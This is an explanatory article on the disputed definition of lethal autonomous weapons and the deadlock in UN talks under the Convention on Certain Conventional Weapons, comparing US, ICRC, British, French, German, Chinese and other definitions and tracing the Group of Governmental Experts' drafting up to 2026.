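# Disputes over the definition of lethal autonomous weapons and the deadlock in UN talks

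## The Geneva talks, the consensus rule and what a definition is for

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone activates the system, it attacks when its sensor data matches target characteristics chosen beforehand. The person in charge may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose pilot picks every target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence.

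States have discussed LAWS in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They have spent much of that time debating how to define the weapons and what role humans must keep. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already requires anyone using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. States disagree about whether to add rules specific to these weapons, and about which weapons those rules would cover.

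### A treaty built from protocols

The main text of the CCW contains general articles and bans no particular weapon. The rules on specific weapons are in five annexed protocols. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with IHL, collected them in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). Protocol I prohibits weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body. Protocol IV, added in 1995, prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers. Protocols II and III, on mines and incendiary weapons, mostly limit how armies may use weapons that remain lawful. Protocol V, from 2003, covers unexploded and abandoned ordnance. A protocol on LAWS could therefore ban them, regulate them or do both, and there are precedents for each.

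A state joining the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may add others later. The treaty register, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists 128 parties with different selections. Israel accepted two of the original three protocols, and the United States, a party since 1995, did not complete the set until 2009. A party that disliked a protocol on LAWS could likewise decline it, so it would not need to block the protocol to avoid being bound. A state that does block one presumably wants to stop the rule from existing at all, because other governments would judge its conduct by the rule even if it had never accepted it.

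Article 8, in the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), lets any party propose a protocol on a category of weapons that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as Depositary, notifies the other parties and must convene a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agree. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in August 2026, recommends this route as a fallback and puts the majority at 65 of the 128 parties. By the coalition's count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the existing draft, one more than the threshold.

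A state can, however, declare itself ready to negotiate without consenting in writing to an Article 8 conference. The article also does not provide for adoption by majority. The conference adopts a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and the parties have never settled anything under the CCW by voting. So although a majority can convene such a conference, it is much less clear that it could adopt a treaty there.

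### The consensus rule

Under the CCW's consensus rule, the parties take a decision only if none of them objects. A government that dislikes a text can still let it through, but any one government can block a text that the other 127 want.

The consensus rule comes as much from practice as from written rules. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only referred decisions to Article 8. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2007) reports that when the conference adopted its rules, the President added that the parties had always worked by consensus and had taken no decision by vote. The parties went further for the expert body that handles LAWS and wrote consensus into its mandate.

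Many others attend but have no say in the decision. Those at the parties' meeting in November 2025 included Egypt (which has signed the CCW but not ratified it), five observer states, the European Union, the ICRC and seven academic and non-governmental organisations, among them Stop Killer Robots, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Outsiders can still shape the wording. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, recounted that delegates spent part of a session in September 2025 on language the ICRC had suggested for the weapons' critical functions, the targeting tasks whose automation makes a weapon autonomous.

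States can use the veto on procedure, including who may attend meetings. In November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties met informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). States can also use the veto to block substantive work. In *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Human Rights Watch blamed a few countries for preventing progress on either incendiary or autonomous weapons at that year's Review Conference, the five-yearly meeting that sets the CCW's direction.

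One argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the main producers of autonomous weapons in the talks. A treaty written without them might change little on the battlefield, and the CCW's preamble stresses the wish to have "militarily significant States" as parties. In September 2026 Russia called the CCW the best available platform for the subject, and the United Kingdom called it uniquely suited, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says the rule is likely to reduce any deal to the lowest common denominator. It also lets any party block a definition over a single word.

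### From discussion to draft elements

The parties moved slowly from talking about LAWS to drafting text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives most of the dates.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The parties agree to hold informal meetings of experts "to discuss the questions" that LAWS raise |
| 2014–2016 | Experts meet informally, once a year |
| 2016 | The Fifth Review Conference creates the Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), open to all parties |
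| November 2017 | The Group meets for the first time |
| 2019 | The parties endorse the Group's guiding principles |
| 2021 | The Group fails to agree on substantive conclusions for the Sixth Review Conference |
| November 2023 | The parties tell the Group to formulate elements of an instrument |
| 2024 | The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduces a "rolling text" of draft elements |

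The 2019 guiding principles established, among other general points, that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they did not specify which weapons count as LAWS. On that question, the Group noted only, in its report that year, that a common understanding of the weapons' characteristics could aid later work.

By 2021 the Group was divided over four policy options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no further legal measures. The 2023 mandate did not settle the disagreement. It asked the Group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so delegates could draft rules without first deciding whether they would be binding. The parties negotiated this wording behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No.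 4* says that civil society observers could not follow the discussion.

In den Bosch built the rolling text from states' proposals and the Group's earlier work, and presented it at the second of the Group's two sessions in 2024. The Group met formally for ten days a year and kept revising the text until September 2026. Every agreed phrase stayed provisional until the Group reached consensus on the whole text. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. By August 2026, the coalition counted more than 70.

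On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted a report by consensus. The report includes a set of elements and, in paragraph 25, a characterization of LAWS. On 21 November the Seventh Review Conference agreed to two more years of work and left open whether the result would be binding, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

### What a definition does

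The definition in a weapons treaty determines which weapons the treaty covers, while the other articles set the rules on whether anyone may use them. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, defines its terms in Article 1 and deals with the protection of civilians in Article 2.

The draft elements on LAWS follow the same plan. Box I of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December, characterizes a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Box I contains no prohibitions. The rules are in Box III, which prohibits, for instance, LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate and any use of LAWS whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also sets conditions for the remaining systems, such as a responsible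 chain of command, limits on the area and duration of an operation, and a means of switching the weapon off in time.

Suppose a warship far out at sea carries a gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them without human help, because no sailor could react quickly enough. The gun identifies, selects and engages targets, so it falls inside Box I, but its use can still be lawful. A missile is a military objective by its nature, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) judged that attacks on such objects carry a significantly lower risk of hitting something protected than attacks on, for example, a civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed for a day. Now suppose the crew leaves the gun in the same mode beside a busy civilian airport, where it cannot reliably tell a missile from an airliner. The definition still covers the gun, but this use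 is unlawful. A pilot who steers a drone by hand into a crowd of civilians also commits a crime, though no definition of LAWS would include that weapon.

Official texts use the term "characterization", while journalists tend to write "definition". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that nearly 130 countries had agreed a text "defining" the weapons. The official term is less final, and the December draft left room for modifying the characterization later and for excluding certain types of system. But a characterization has almost the same function as a definition, because it determines which systems are covered when other paragraphs prohibit or require something of "LAWS". The ICRC called the version in the draft report of July 2026 a "workable and principled definition".

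Many states and campaigners want to use this division between scope and rules to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which they call a two-tier approach. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for such a protocol in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The approach needs a broad definition, because one that covered only the banned weapons would leave nothing to regulate. The approach does not settle which weapons belong in each tier. Stop Killer Robots would ban systems that target people as well as those that humans cannot meaningfully control. The December draft did not ban systems that target people, and its prohibitions stayed close to what IHL already forbids.

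### Why states fight over scope

A government takes a risk by accepting a definition that covers its lawful weapons, because the rules attached to the definition can change while its scope stays the same. In August 2026 the ICRC asked for two additions to the draft: a ban on LAWS that target people, and a restriction of all other LAWS to objects that are military by nature. Both proposals kept paragraph 25's characterization of LAWS. The gun on the warship would comply with both. A system built to attack any vehicle carrying soldiers, including requisitioned buses, would violate the second, although its owner might have accepted the characterization when the attached rules added no new obligations. The drafting history gives some basis for this worry. The restriction to military objects had appeared in earlier versions of the rolling text but was gone by July 2026, so a state agreeing to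 the scope could not know which rules would finally apply.

If a weapon falls outside the definition, none of the new instrument's rules apply to it, and only the general law of armed conflict still governs it. A government that wants few limits on its weapons therefore has reason to prefer a definition that excludes those it owns or plans to build, while supporters of strong rules have an interest in a broader one. The ICRC called the characterization the foundation for all the later provisions and urged states not to reduce its scope.

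Delegates can argue for days over one verb because each verb in the definition can add a condition. Requiring a LAWS to "identify, select and engage" unaided sets three conditions instead of the two in "select and engage", and may exclude a system that leaves identification to a person. "Identify" was in dispute at the five-day session of September 2025, where the Group discussed a revised Box I on Thursday and the ICRC's wording on critical functions on Friday.

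### Three explanations of the vagueness

After more than a decade, much of the wording was still open. One explanation is that autonomous weapons really are hard to define, because autonomy comes in degrees and the technology keeps changing. On this account, states cannot responsibly regulate a class of weapons they cannot define, so agreeing on a definition should make negotiation easier.

Campaigners more often describe the dispute over definitions as a means of delay. Human Rights Watch attributed the years of stalemate largely to states "weaponizing" consensus. A dispute over terms is a convenient way to delay because a government can prolong it without saying that it opposes a treaty. If the campaigners are right, the same governments should find a new objection once the wording is settled.

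The remaining explanation is that vagueness is useful. Diplomats speak of constructive ambiguity when parties deliberately choose wording that each can read in its own way. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" worked somewhat like this in 2023, when it let supporters and opponents of a treaty draft the same text. If this explanation is right, states should accept the words and then keep disagreeing about what they mean. The explanations can also all be true at once, each applying to different states or different words.

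## How much autonomy makes an autonomous weapon

Autonomy comes in degrees, so anyone who defines an autonomous weapon has to choose a threshold. A mine that explodes under a tank acts without human help, and so would a machine that understood a commander's plan and worked out how to carry it out. Governments have set the threshold at very different points between the two. In 2018 the Group doubted that technical criteria alone could set it, because one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy in different functions and because ideas of autonomy change as technology does.

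In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve definitions put forward between 2012 and 2020 by ten states, the ICRC and NATO. Twelve is a generous count because Norway had not yet settled on a legal definition, NATO's text covers autonomous systems of every kind, and Israel's entry is mostly a warning against speaking of weapons as "deciding" anything. Autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human control and the weapon's purpose recur across the definitions, but each definition stresses different features, so governments that use the same term often mean different weapons. By August 2020, thirty states had reportedly endorsed a ban without a shared definition of the weapons to be banned.

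The main definitions differ on five questions: which tasks the machine performs unaided, how sophisticated it must be, whether it must learn, whether a human can stop it, and whether weapons already in service count.

### Selecting and engaging: the US and ICRC definitions

The US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons by the tasks they can perform. Under its Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US paper for the Group, repeats this wording. A weapon that meets this test is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it.

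The directive's other category, the semi-autonomous weapon, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still search for possible targets and point them out, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the impact. The category includes missiles that lock on only after launch, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. A missile's classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it. The same missile would look much more like an autonomous weapon if the crew fired it into an area where they knew of no particular target.

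A low threshold restricts the Pentagon little, because its directive requires a review of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as those systems do not select humans as targets. It does not apply at all to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) kept this structure and extended the exemption to supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The revised directive still prohibits no particular weapon, as Breaking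 Defense reported on its release. The 2012 version never used the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each strike, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Both versions require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard separate from the definition of an autonomous weapon.

The January 2023 text was still the latest version when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March 2026. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that the update should keep the select-and-engage test but change what it applies to. People still read "weapon system"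 as the drone or the missile. But software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can also select and engage, so CSIS wanted the definition to cover any "agent" with that ability, including software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposed a smaller change, tighter wording for categories that people routinely confuse.

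In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If those actions include selecting and engaging targets, the systems would still count as autonomous even with humans monitoring them.

The ICRC's 2016 definition is also based on the tasks a weapon performs. It covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. As Taddeo and Blanchard quote the definition, selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. How the weapon moves is irrelevant. A drone that a pilot flies to the battlefield is autonomous if it then finds and strikes targets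 unaided, while a drone that navigates by itself but waits for a human to choose the target is not. The Group's drafts later took the same approach.

The scholar Heather Roff complained that the US text leaves unclear whether "select" includes detecting a target. If it does not, a reader may assume that a human does the detecting and overlook the hardest part of the problem. The ICRC's list addresses this by spelling out the verbs, but it leaves a smaller ambiguity about whether a weapon must perform every step or only some. Switzerland avoided the issue in 2016 with a still lower threshold, under which it is enough for a weapon to partially replace a human in tasks that IHL governs.

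### The British threshold: understanding intent

The UK defined autonomy by how sophisticated the machine is. A 2011 Ministry of Defence definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction". According to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre, this seems to demand a level of self-awareness close to general artificial intelligence. British doctrine of 2017, which Taddeo and Blanchard list under 2018, kept the phrase. It describes a system that uses its understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a human may still be present.

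In a 2016 statement to the CCW talks, the UK went further. It said an autonomous system would have to understand what a commander intends and, "perhaps more importantly", why. The system would then decide whether to attack or abort, and would do more than follow rules within defined parameters. Yet NATO's definition, which the UK also adopted, describes an autonomous system as acting "within defined parameters". The UK did not withdraw its earlier texts, so it had several inconsistent tests in force. A House of Lords committee called the British approach out of step with that of the UK's partners, who looked at whether a human intervenes. The UK later declined to adopt any definition.

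The 2017 US paper makes a good argument against tests of this kind. The law of war regulates how people use a rocket, whether it burns solid or liquid fuel. It should likewise regulate how people use an autonomous weapon, whatever type of algorithm picks the target. Both crude and sophisticated programs can kill civilians, and the person who launches the weapon has to know what it will do in either case. A threshold based on machine reasoning also becomes outdated quickly, as the paper warned.

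Taddeo and Blanchard criticised the British threshold for a different reason. They wrote in 2022 that the definition covered nothing, because AI systems lacked the understanding it requires and were very unlikely to gain it. Their prediction looks weaker now. CSIS describes the aim of current drone development as a machine that receives a goal and then plans its route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. It considers Russia's V2U drone the closest so far. British doctrine gives no way to test whether such a machine "understands intent". The threshold is therefore vague as well as high, and a government could argue for a long time that no machine had reached it.

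### Full autonomy in France and Germany

France's 2016 paper described LAWS as fully autonomous future systems that "do not currently exist". They would move, adapt to their surroundings, choose targets and fire without human intervention or approval, and would have "absolutely no link (communication or control)" with the chain of command. Under this wording, a weapon with a working radio link to the chain of command is not a LAWS, even if nobody ever uses the link. Germany's similar but shorter 2020 definition describes LAWS as completely excluding humans from decisions about their use.

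Both texts conflate two properties that Taddeo and Blanchard separate. A machine acts without *intervention* if it needs no human input to do its task. It is outside human *control* if nobody can constrain, watch or stop it. A ship's defence system that can open fire unaided while an officer stands ready to switch it off has only the first property. The US definition separates the two by counting human-supervised weapons as autonomous. A definition that requires both properties excludes every supervised weapon from discussion, along with the question of what good supervision would look like.

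The Netherlands' 2017 definition shows that these choices are independent of one another. It does not require intelligence, only that the weapon selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria after a human decides to deploy it, and that humans cannot stop the attack once it is launched. A primitive weapon can therefore meet a definition that excludes a sophisticated one with an abort button. Delegations at the April 2018 talks discussed the "stop button" as a characteristic of LAWS, along with self-learning and whether such weapons exist yet, according to a summary held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

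### China's five characteristics

China set the highest threshold. In a position paper of April 2018 it named five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a sufficient charge and has the means to kill.
- **Autonomy:** humans neither intervene nor exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can end the operation once it has started.
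- **Indiscriminate effect:** the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** the device learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

The paper introduced the list with the words "should include but not be limited to", which leaves room for further conditions that would narrow the category. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) removed most of the doubt. It divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, gave the same five characteristics for the unacceptable ones, and proposed that states consider a legal ban on systems with "all of the five", modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. It described acceptable systems as possibly highly autonomous but always under human control, able to be suspended by people at any time, and able to comply with IHL. Each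 country would decide for itself how to regulate them.

Some weapons fit neither category. A weapon that nobody can recall but that never learns is not banned, because it lacks one of the five characteristics, and it is not acceptable either, because humans cannot suspend it. The paper contains no rule for such weapons, and a great many real weapons could be among them. China did ask for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, and added that dividing weapons into these categories should not hamper further work on a definition.

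Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the five conditions exclude a highly autonomous weapon that can tell legitimate targets from others but has slight human involvement. They also exclude one with a failsafe for shutting it down. In 2011, the Chinese military's own dictionary had defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" far more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania conceded that the entry was old, and it defines a different term, but it shows that Chinese officers could describe such weapons without requiring them to be impossible to shut down.

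### Whether the weapon must learn

Of the twelve definitions, only the Chinese and the French mention learning. Taddeo and Blanchard consider its absence from the others a serious gap. A weapon that adapts in use is harder to predict. It also complicates the legal review that states must carry out on new weapons, because it keeps changing after the reviewers have tested it.

This is a good reason to make rules about learning, but not to make learning a condition of being an autonomous weapon, since that would exclude every weapon that runs on fixed rules. Taddeo and Blanchard avoid this mistake. They propose defining an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, without another agent's direct intervention, and that can "identify, select or attack" a target in the same way. An internal state is roughly the machine's configuration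 at a given moment, so a munition changes state when it moves from searching to attacking. A munition that learns also revises the rules by which it makes such changes, which the definition allows but does not require.

Their definition decides some contested cases, although they call it value-neutral. It excludes landmines because, they say, a mine merely reacts to a trigger. Yet their own example of a weapon without learning is a sensor that detects an incoming object and sets off a shot, which is hard to distinguish from a mine with a longer range. And because the definition uses the word "or", a system that only identified targets for a human to attack might qualify.

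### Six weapons under four definitions

The table applies four of the definitions to six kinds of weapon. Its classifications follow from the wording of each definition, and the governments concerned might dispute some of them.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC (2016) | UK doctrine | China's five characteristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |
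| Ship's close-in defence gun, automatic mode | Autonomous, human-supervised | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Autonomous in most uses | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Semi-autonomous | Depends on when it locks on | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |
| Drone whose operator locks the target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |
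| Targeting aid with human approval | Semi-autonomous, together with its weapon | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |

An anti-vehicle mine detects a vehicle and destroys it with nobody present, which is enough to meet the ICRC's definition. It would probably meet the US definition as well, but the US directive exempts mines by name. A simple mine fails the Chinese test only because it does not learn. It meets the other criteria because it carries a lethal charge, works without human control, cannot be called back and explodes under a bus as readily as under a tank.

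The ship's gun selects and engages incoming missiles by itself. The US directive classes it as autonomous, but because the crew can override it, the directive labels it "human-supervised" and may exempt it from the senior review. The Chinese test excludes it on three separate grounds, since the crew can stop it, it fires at a narrow class of objects, and it does not learn.

A radar-hunting loitering munition circles over an area until it picks up radar signals, then dives on the transmitter. Its operator chooses the area and the type of signal, but the munition selects which radar to attack. That makes it autonomous under the ICRC's definition and normally under the Pentagon's. An operator who launched it at a particular battery already under observation could argue that it was semi-autonomous, because the Pentagon's directive lets a human select a "specific target group". It is not a LAWS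 under China's definition, because it attacks only radars and its capabilities stay fixed.

Whether a fire-and-forget missile meets the ICRC's definition depends on when it locks on to its target. If the pilot locks it on to a tank before firing, a human has selected the target and the missile only follows it, so it falls outside the definition. If it locks on after launch, it searches for and detects the tank itself. The ICRC counts both steps as part of selection, so it is arguable whether this version meets the definition. The Pentagon treats both versions as semi-autonomous, subject to its condition about tactics. Under the Chinese scheme, the pilot's choice of target is enough to rule out full autonomy, and the missile also does not evolve.

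The drone needs a human to mark the target on a screen. Software then flies the last stretch, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio link. The Pentagon regards this as terminal guidance towards a selected target, and the ICRC regards the human as having performed the critical function of selection. The drone also fails to meet China's condition of autonomy, because a human chose the target.

A targeting aid searches sensor data and proposes targets, but a person must approve before any attack. The ICRC's definition excludes it because it does not attack, even though it may do most of the selecting. The US directive lists cueing targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function, provided the human keeps the decision. The aid also does not meet China's condition of no human intervention, since a person has to approve. Under the Swiss wording, it might well count as an autonomous weapon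 because it partly replaces a human in the targeting cycle.

None of the six has to understand what a commander wants or why, which explains the whole British column. Each matches signals against a pattern or follows an instruction.

### Supporting a ban that changes nothing

A government with all six weapons could sign a ban on LAWS under the British or the Chinese definition, keep them all, and continue developing better ones. Under the Chinese definition, an off switch is enough to make a new weapon lawful, even if the crew is unlikely to use it.

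On 13 April 2018, days after China circulated its five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), the delegation explained that the ban would cover use, but not development or production. Kania noted that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms the same day. An army would also hardly want the weapons that China offered to give up. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Kania expected China's centralised command to insist on control over its machines in any case.

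The British position had a similar effect, though the UK did not offer a treaty. The UK said it had no plans to develop or acquire LAWS. The campaign group Article 36 replied that such statements could appear progressive without limiting the growth of autonomy in British weapons.

A government's threshold for autonomy does not predict its view of a treaty. At the April 2018 meeting, France, Israel, Russia, the UK and the US all explicitly rejected negotiations on new law, although France and the UK had high thresholds and the US a low one. A high threshold can let a state support a ban that covers no existing weapons, but it can also let opponents argue that regulation can wait because the weapons do not exist. Russia argued in 2017 that humanity's understanding of LAWS was still too approximate for preventive prohibitions.

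A narrow definition does not prove bad faith either. China explained its position in 2022 by saying that much of the technology has civilian uses, and that wider discussions would raise more objections and make any outcome harder to reach. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that rules aimed at future systems can get ahead of the technology, but they think such rules neglect weapons that armies already have. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), traces the rival definitions to a combination of differences in technology, strategic interest and ethics. We cannot tell from a definition's wording which of these mattered most to a given government, but a ban based on China's definition would cover almost nothing.

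### Old weapons under a low threshold

Defenders of a high threshold point out, correctly, that a low one covers defensive systems that are decades old. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* counts mines among the weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions, and describes defensive systems as the most common type. Close-in guns, for example, protect sailors from missiles and have little in common with the machines that alarm the public. Russia (2018) held that existing highly automated or autonomous systems should not count as LAWS. China's 2022 paper warned that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence.

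The ICRC deliberately included existing weapons in its definition. Governments can use experience with these weapons to examine what makes some autonomous weapons acceptable, such as a narrow class of targets or a crew that can intervene, and then check whether a new weapon has the same safeguards. Classifying a weapon as autonomous does not mean banning it, as the Pentagon's treatment of supervised defensive weapons shows.

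Russia's premise is also flawed, because which weapons count as "existing" depends on when the rules take effect. If every weapon in service is exempt, states have an incentive to field new ones before the rules arrive, and each year of talks makes more weapons exempt.

In 2017, Norway offered a better way to exempt old weapons by excluding highly automatic systems that operate within tight limits of space and time. This would exempt the ship's gun, which fires at close range for a few seconds, but still cover a loitering munition that searches a wide area for hours. The distinction also matters in law, because a commander can foresee the gun's effects far better than the munition's. The drawback is that someone has to decide how tight the limits must be.

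Koniar (2024) argued in *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that neither of the two usual approaches, one based on the human's relation to the machine and the other on the complexity of its decisions, yields a definition fit to base regulation on. The British experience supports this argument about complexity. The US directive is a partial counterexample for the human's relation to the machine, because officials have applied a select-and-engage test for fourteen years. But they apply it inside one government, where three officials can settle a doubtful case. The CCW's 128 parties have no such reviewers, and each would classify its own weapons.

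## Whether to agree a definition before negotiating rules

If every government is to classify its own weapons, it seems sensible to agree on the categories before writing rules for them. Some delegations have argued for this order since the Group's early meetings. Others preferred to start on the rules with a rough description of the weapons and settle the exact scope during the negotiations. The Group eventually took the second approach, but only after years without either a definition or a draft.

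### The case for defining first

The argument for agreeing a definition first is that a government cannot apply a ban on LAWS until it knows which weapons are LAWS. The definition also has to be clear enough that the lawyers who review new weapons and the officers who use them reach the same answer about the same weapon. A vague definition may lead companies and laboratories to avoid lawful work near the boundary, including civilian robotics that uses the same sensors and software as weapons.

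Russia (2018) made much of this case in an April working paper, writing that the discussion could hardly advance without first clarifying a working definition and the weapons' basic functions. Some states counted semi-autonomous and automated systems as LAWS, while others thought LAWS did not exist yet, so delegates were talking about different things. Russia also wanted a definition that would not undermine peaceful research in robotics and artificial intelligence.

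Russia asked only for a working definition, but its requirements were demanding. The definition had to describe the types of weapon it covered and the conditions for producing, testing and using them. It had to allow for future development and make sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. It also had to exclude existing highly automated systems and avoid sorting weapons into "bad" and "good". Conditions on production and use are rules, so the definition would have contained part of the treaty it was supposed to precede. And since Russia thought no LAWS were operating yet, experts from all these professions would have had to agree on a detailed description of weapons that nobody had built.

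Russia offered some of its defence ministry's definitions as examples. One describes an autonomous weapons system as unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that works autonomously, by remote control or by a combination of the two. This would include a remotely driven combat vehicle but exclude a loitering munition that chooses its own target. Such a definition would hardly have helped delegates decide which weapons to discuss.

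Five months earlier, in a statement of 10 November 2017, Russia had instead argued that defining the weapons was too hard, not yet necessary and a threat to legitimate technology, according to Defense One (2017). It called the lack of working samples the main problem. If the Group had followed both papers, it would have waited for working weapons before attempting a definition, and for a definition before discussing rules. In a milder submission to the UN in 2024, Russia said that the lack of an agreed definition complicated the topic, and that a common working understanding could give a clearer idea of the subject.

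China's position is harder to classify. According to Lawfare, its April 2018 paper with the five characteristics did not support a binding instrument and only stressed the need to fully consider how general legal norms applied. China's later proposals paired a particular definition with a ban to fit it, which is different from insisting that definitions must always come before rules.

Some who did not oppose a treaty also wanted a definition. Reaching Critical Will lists a 2017 Belgian paper entitled *Towards a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) notes that some delegations considered a working definition "essential to fully address the potential risks posed", a position that a government seeking strict rules could also take.

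It must be clear what a rule covers by the time it binds anyone, and reviewers need to know the boundary when they apply it, but neither point requires negotiators to agree on that boundary before they start. The more practical complaint, that people were talking past one another, had some basis. DIIS found that rival ideas of autonomy complicated the Group's first meeting, in November 2017, and took up most of its five days. But a rough description might have been enough to clear up the confusion.

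### Describing the weapons instead

The United States proposed such a description at the same meeting. It considered a working definition unnecessary and wanted the Group to build a general understanding of the weapons' characteristics. A list of characteristics describes what a term usually refers to without settling which weapons it covers.

The United States gave a legal reason for this order, saying that lawyers generally write a definition for a specific rule and "not in the abstract". The CCW's amended protocol on mines, for example, defines a "remotely-delivered mine" because it restricts such mines. The parties had not decided to make any rule on LAWS, so there was no rule for which to write a definition. The United States also warned against drafting a working definition as a description of weapons to ban, because delegates would then bargain over which weapons it covered before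 they understood the issues. In the meantime, it argued, the existing law of war applied to these weapons regardless of what they were called.

The Group put "characterization of the systems under consideration" on its 2018 agenda. Its Chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, described four approaches in the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). The "separative" approach kept the features relevant to the CCW's purposes and set aside the rest. Under the "cumulative" approach, delegates would list all the proposed features and test each one against technical, humanitarian or security criteria. The "accountability" approach focused on which functions and decisions people hand over to machines, and whether states and humans would remain answerable in a given scenario. The fourth approach started from the consequences that states sought or wanted to avoid.

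The choice of approach changes what delegates ask about even a simple feature such as a stop button. With a master list, they ask whether the button is relevant to the CCW. Under the accountability approach, they would ask whether an officer in a particular battle could press it in time. If they started from consequences, they would ask whether weapons without a button cause the harm they want to prevent, which is already a policy question.

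Gill's summary also recorded that delegates could proceed step by step, without agreeing on every characteristic at the outset. They could leave disputes over lethality, the stop button, self-learning, and whether LAWS already existed for later. These were among the questions on which national definitions differed most, so the Group could work without first settling its worst disagreements. Delegates were still arguing about lethality in the Group's last week, eight years later.

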